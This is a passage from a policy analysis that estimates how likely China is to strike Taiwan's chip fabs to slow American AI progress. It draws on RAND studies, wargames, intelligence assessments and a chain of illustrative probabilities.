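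This is useful evidence about how governments might reason. We have found no Chinese official or scholar who discusses destroying TSMC to slow American AI, but this American strategist discusses bombing Chinese data centres for much the same reason. In his scenario, the United States has fallen behind even though it isn't short of chips, which suggests that fear of losing the race is a more basic motive for an attack than being cut off. His choice of target also fits the timing problem with MAIM, because a state reacting to a sudden breakthrough would attack the data centres.

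Stokes's reading of China makes the scenario less urgent. He finds that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

Chinese planners will presumably read such reports too. If they began to expect American strikes on their data centres, they might threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs in return. The threat would put the fabs in more danger during a crisis, but any attack would be retaliation. China would also have a reason to leave the fabs standing until an American strike, because destroying them earlier would remove the threat.

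### Mutual assurance and riding out an attack

Two of MAIM's critics at RAND have since worked on alternatives. For the period when either country might think the other is on the verge of superintelligence, Mazarr proposes that both accept restraint, reassure each other and make themselves more resilient instead of threatening preventive war. Reassurance is difficult for the reasons Patell and Guest identified, above all that the leading country may change its mind once it has overwhelming power. Trump and Xi made a small start after their May 2026 meeting by telling their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS.

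Resilience doesn't require trust, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make it the centre of their proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They draw on the Cold War, when each side had a reason to launch its bombers and missiles early because an enemy could destroy them on the ground. Submarines and hardened silos eased that pressure, because a government that could ride out a first strike and still respond had less need to launch early. They want to make the American AI industry similarly able to absorb an attack, and to do so without slowing its progress.

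Building up a reserve of chips, as countries do with oil, would not protect the United States against an attack on its supply. We calculate that the country would need about 23 million H100 equivalents in storage to keep its compute growing 2.6-fold a year through a six-month stoppage that began at the end of 2026. That is more than all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips in storage also do no work and soon become outdated, so stockpiling them would delay American AI much as an attack would.

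The United States would do better to prepare to make and package chips elsewhere. In our contest model, the case most favourable to China has an *r* of 0.42 if American supply never recovers and 0.28 if Arizona takes over. Under our middle estimate of retaliation, an attack would be barely worthwhile for China at 0.42 and clearly not worthwhile at 0.28. Arizona's packaging plants aren't ready yet, so Washington would have to start well before a crisis. It would also have to tell Beijing, because a secret plan would shorten the disruption to supply but wouldn't discourage an attack.

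Plans to manage without Taiwan's fabs could be unpopular there, because voters might conclude that the United States was preparing to abandon Taiwan. Chinese propaganda would certainly encourage that belief. Washington could more easily answer the charge if it paired the plans with continued support for Taiwan's defence, and if its officials stopped talking about blowing up TSMC.

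## Putting a probability on a denial attack

How much Washington should spend on spare packaging plants depends on how likely an attack is. We have found no published probability for a strike on Taiwan's fabs meant to slow American AI. The closest research is on whether the race for AGI could lead to a preventive war of any kind.

### Preventive war over AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest answer. The two RAND researchers identified the conditions that push states towards preventive war and asked how AGI would affect them. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes their four variables, which are roughly:

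1. how leaders expect the balance of power to shift
2. how well each way of preventing the shift would work
3. what each of those ways would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as bullying once the rival is stronger

The first three are close to the terms in our test of whether an attack is worthwhile. The fourth isn't in that test, and it can change the result considerably. Under our middle estimate of retaliation, an attack had to cut the chance of American dominance by at least 0.42 to be worthwhile. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance of an equally damaging war later anyway, and thinks striking now would take its place. Half of the 38 points of expected retaliation no longer count against the attack, and the threshold falls to 0.23.

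Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect this to happen fast and to give the first country to build it a permanent lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Leaders convinced that AGI will have these effects might attack, but only if they also believe that force could work without setting off a general war that would ruin them just as surely as falling behind.

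Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. "Low" could mean 0.5% or 10%. The abstract of the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war unlikely, but it compares the likelihood of "preventive attacks" instead of preventive wars. The difference matters for Taiwan because China might hope that a strike on the fabs would stop short of war.

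The four variables suggest that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that fears a rival's AGI has only a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better means of attack and better defences against retaliation, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack while it is behind.

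Even if attacks to preserve a monopoly are the more likely kind, nuclear history suggests they could still be very rare. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and some American officers and public figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had one, but President Truman never ordered an attack. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike on its nuclear programme.

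A Chinese denial attack would aim to prevent an American monopoly on AGI, which makes it the less likely kind of attack. This is mildly reassuring, but the same finding implies that the United States would be the more likely attacker if it got AGI first, and Chinese leaders can infer this. If they expected Washington to defend a monopoly by force, they would have more reason to think conflict inevitable and to act before the monopoly existed. The general finding may also understate the danger to Taiwan's fabs, because most ways of stopping a rival's AGI by force involve attacking the rival's own territory, and the fabs are outside the United States.

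### Why forecasts of sabotage run higher

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, expect states to be far less patient. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable threatening projects. Taken literally, this already looks too strong. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, and it has responded with export restrictions, smuggling and chips of its own. Hendrycks and his colleagues could reply that the American lead in models is only months, and that their prediction will be tested if that lead grows.

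The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Burdette and Demelash judge the chance of war, while the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe starts with spying and hacking. Sabotage could be common even if war is very rare, so evidence of spying, hacking or sabotage is poor evidence that China would fire missiles at TSMC.

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a threat against American data centres, but it doesn't apply to Taiwan's fabs, which are far fewer and much closer to China. His other argument does apply to the fabs. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment threatens a country with defeat. He writes that, according to most reports on Chinese official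 thinking, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, but he accepts that a single obvious threshold could change this.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason for doubt. AGI could make better decisions than people and would certainly make faster ones, but armies using it would still face most of the problems that make decisive victory over a great power hard. If policymakers agree, preventive conflict over AGI "should be unlikely". But a leader who disagreed might attack even if the argument were correct.

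### What crisis games can show

Nobody can observe how governments behave on the verge of AGI, so researchers ask people to act it out. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants had to recommend a course of action to the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had passed a threshold amounting to AGI.

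The first part roughly reverses Thompson's worry, because here the Americans feared that China would get AGI first. Participants differed in how seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China, depending on what they thought a country would gain by getting AGI first. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants more worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

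In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, including those of China and the United States. Teams that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

It would be a mistake to treat the share of wargames that end in an attack as the probability of a real one. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, pointed out in September 2026 that most wargames have few runs and uncontrolled variables, and that they give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". Players come expecting to act, and nobody dies if they choose badly. A few runs without an attack are also weak evidence of safety. If nobody attacked in six runs of a game, the true rate of attack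 could still be as high as 39%, because a rate that high would produce six peaceful runs about 5% of the time.

Games are better at showing why people choose as they do, as another article in War on the Rocks argued in April 2026. The useful result from Two Moonshots is that people's beliefs about the reward for being first affected how much risk they would accept. An estimate will therefore go wrong if it treats Beijing's beliefs about AI and its willingness to risk war as separate.

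### Forecasts about Taiwan

Forecasts of a war over Taiwan are much easier to find. The US intelligence agencies published their latest Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026. Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026) quotes their judgement that the leadership in Beijing did "not currently plan to execute an invasion" in 2027 and had set no date for unification. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes another, that Chinese officials see an invasion as "extremely challenging" with "a high risk of failure".

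The agencies were describing current plans and gave no probability. The word "unlikely" in the headline is a newspaper's paraphrase. In the agencies' published standards, it means a chance of 20% to 45%, which is higher than most readers would guess. Plans can also change. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) also reports the Pentagon's view, from late 2025, that China was preparing its forces to be able to win a war over the island by 2027. The two judgements are compatible because the agencies' concerns intentions and the Pentagon's concerns capability.

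The published accounts of the assessment barely mention AI chips. According to Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026), the agencies think China is keeping the option of force to achieve unification and to counter what it sees as American efforts to use Taiwan to contain it. The second purpose is the closest to a motive for denial, but it is much broader than chips. Particle News' *U.S. Intelligence* summarises a warning that a conflict would disrupt critical technology supply chains, but this describes the loss of chips as a consequence of war rather than a reason for it.

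Surveys of experts have similar limits. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, only 27% of the American experts and 17% of the Taiwanese experts thought China could carry out an effective amphibious invasion of Taiwan, though most in both groups thought it could blockade the island. In early 2025 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, reported that 65% of the people it surveyed agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. The 65% is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability they gave to an attack. All of them might have agreed if each had put the chance at 55%, and perhaps none would have if each had put it at 45%.

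On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if China invades Taiwan by a certain date, and the price implies a probability. For rare events, that probability tends to be too high. If the market puts the chance of invasion at 2%, someone who thinks it is 0.3% could bet against it, but would have to lock up 98 cents for a year to earn 2 cents. A government bond may pay more, so few people bother to make the bets that would lower the price.

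None of these forecasts measures the chance of a denial attack. Most of the invasions they cover would happen for political reasons. A missile strike on the fabs without a landing might not count as an invasion, so a contract could pay nothing even if the attack took place. China would also need long and visible preparations to invade, so a judgement about its invasion plans is less informative about a strike.

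### A chain of four judgements

With no direct forecast to use, one way to estimate the risk is to break it into steps. For China to launch a denial attack in peacetime, its leaders would have to make four judgements:

1. A decisive American lead is near.
2. An attack would delay that lead by enough to be useful.
3. Other means of dealing with it are insufficient.
4. The retaliation is acceptable.

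The table gives illustrative probabilities for the period to the end of 2030. Each is the chance that Beijing makes that judgement if it has made all the ones above it.

| Judgement | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive American lead is near | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| An attack would delay it enough | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Other means are insufficient | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The retaliation is acceptable | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
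| **Chance of a denial attack by the end of 2030** | **0.24%** | **1.0%** | **5.4%** |

These numbers are guesses. The high result is more than 20 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

The first figure is low for several reasons. Beijing turned away H200s this year, and Mazarr's sources describe Chinese experts who expect a gradual competition. Oscar Delaney writes in his IAPS article that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A reader who replied to Delaney's essay on AI and war expects even very advanced AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses appearing gradually. But the period covers four years, and Chinese opinion could change quickly if AI began to transform the American economy or armed forces.

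The second figure is higher because leaders who had reached that point would probably notice that the United States could lose two or three years of growth in compute. But they would also have to expect AGI to arrive late enough for the loss to matter, and Chinese fabs to make good use of the time. The third figure takes into account that China has other options, since it can bargain with rare earths, it has hackers, and its laboratories might catch up. The figure isn't lower because leaders who already believe that a decisive American lead is near have presumably lost some faith in these options.

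The fourth figure has the widest range relative to its size, and it depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do. Leaders who shared our middle estimate of retaliation would almost never attack, because to be worthwhile an attack would have to reduce the chance of American dominance by about as much as it does in the best case in our contest model. We still assign 15%, because leaders might expect a milder response, believe war is inevitable, or gamble as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

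The historical base rate of about 0.7% a year would give 2.8% over four years, which falls between the middle and high results. This is somewhat reassuring about the method, though the base rate depends largely on the rule used to calculate it.

Delaney published a chain of probabilities for a related question. He multiplies his 70% chance that China would fear a decisive American advantage by a 60% chance that it would then act to delay American AI by at least six months and a 60% chance that the United States would back down, to get about 25%. An attack doesn't require the United States to back down, and without that step the result is 42%.

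This is much higher than our estimate, mainly because it covers much more. Delaney's list of possible actions runs from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and he expects the more severe ones to be much less likely. Destroying TSMC isn't on the list. His first step is also easier to satisfy than ours, because it concerns what China would expect if the United States alone had superintelligence, whereas ours requires Beijing to think that something like this is about to happen. If one in 40 of the Chinese campaigns that Delaney expects consisted of destroying Taiwan's fabs, his figures would also give about 1%.

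### Judgements that move together

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have occurred. The usual error is to estimate each step separately and then multiply. Delaney calls his steps "largely independent", but he also notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected a fierce American response.

To see how large the error can be, suppose there is a 20% chance that by 2030 China's leadership will be alarmed and an 80% chance that it will be calm.

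| Judgement | Alarmed leadership | Calm leadership | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive American lead is near | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| An attack would delay it enough | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Other means are insufficient | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| The retaliation is acceptable | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Product** | **17.6%** | **0.06%** | **0.55%** |

The correct answer is 20% of 17.6% plus 80% of 0.06%, or about 3.6%, more than six times the 0.55% you would get by multiplying the averages. Nearly all the risk comes from the alarmed leadership, because the same fear affects every judgement. Two Moonshots suggests that real people behave somewhat like this.

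Something that supports one judgement can weaken another. If Chinese leaders thought American laboratories were a few months from AGI, they would be certain that a decisive lead was near, but they would also know that destroying the fabs would come too late to prevent it. Rapid progress at SMIC would make a delay more useful to China but a decisive American lead less likely. These effects lower the estimate, so a reader who allows only for fear spreading from one judgement to the next will raise it too much.

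The number of steps can also mislead. Five steps with an 80% chance each multiply to 33%, and ten multiply to 11%, so almost any outcome looks improbable if it is split into enough steps. A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. Chinese leaders might attack without considering the alternatives, because they misread an American move, or because a faction wanted to prove its resolve. We think such routes are less likely than the one in the chain, but they are a reason to treat 0.24% as too confident.

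### Fabs lost in a war about something else

The chain leaves out wars that start for other reasons, which are probably the greater danger to chip supply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a war or blockade over Taiwan's political status by the end of 2030.

| How the fabs stop | Illustrative chance | Denial attack? |
|---|---|---|
| China attacks them in peacetime to slow American AI | 1% | Yes |
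| A war starts over Taiwan's status, and China then destroys them to slow American AI | 1% (a tenth of such wars) | Yes, but AI didn't cause the war |
| A war or blockade over Taiwan's status stops them in some other way | 6% (six-tenths of such wars) | No |

The fabs would then have an 8% chance of stopping, and denial would be the purpose in a quarter of those cases. The 8% matters to a company that buys chips from TSMC. Someone deciding whether export controls make war more likely should look mainly at the first row, and at whether AI might affect the timing of a war over Taiwan's status. Using the 8% for that decision would exaggerate what chip sales could prevent.

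The middle row is easy to overlook. A war would already have brought many of the consequences that deter China from attacking the fabs, even more than a blockade would. Delaney similarly thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. Even if the chance of a peacetime attack were almost zero, a small chance of war could leave a real risk of deliberate denial.

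### Signs that should change the estimate

| Judgement | Signs that should raise the estimate | Signs that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive American lead is near | Senior Chinese officials warn of a point of no return, or SMIC moves its best lines from phones to AI chips | Chinese models stay within months of American ones, and Beijing keeps turning away foreign chips |
| An attack would delay it enough | American compute grows faster while still depending on Taiwan | Packaging plants open in Arizona |
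| Other means are insufficient | Talks fail, and China withholds rare earths from chipmakers without asking for anything in return | Beijing and Washington trade chips for concessions, or agree on ways to check each other's AI projects |
| The retaliation is acceptable | American leaders suggest that Taiwan isn't worth a war, or China prepares its economy for a complete break with the West | Allies agree in advance to cut off chipmaking supplies after an attack |

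Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened data centres so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would do little to help a country that had lost its source of new chips. The equivalent protection for chip supply is packaging capacity outside Taiwan, which is easy to track because companies announce when plants open.

Talks on AI could also affect the estimate. AI was among the topics for Xi's visit to the White House in September, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). If officials regularly used the AI channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in May, Beijing could raise its fears there. That would be a reason to lower the estimate, but the agreement alone is not.

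No single sign should move the estimate very far. Suppose a sign is four times as likely to appear if China is heading for an attack as if it isn't. Seeing it raises a 1% chance of an attack to about 4%. A second sign of the same strength raises it to about 14%, but only if the two have separate causes. If a congressional ban on servicing Chinese companies' machines led them to stockpile foreign parts and also led SMIC to move its lines to AI chips, the second sign would add very little to the first.

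The absence of signs is also less reassuring for some judgements than for others. Outsiders can see plants being built and trade talks failing, but they may not see a change in what Xi believes about AI, which could follow from a few private briefings. Learning that China's leaders thought a decisive American lead was near would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 3.4% in the middle column of our chain, and from 5.4% to 10.8% in the high column. Finding out what Xi's advisers tell him about AGI is therefore at least as useful to intelligence agencies as counting missiles.
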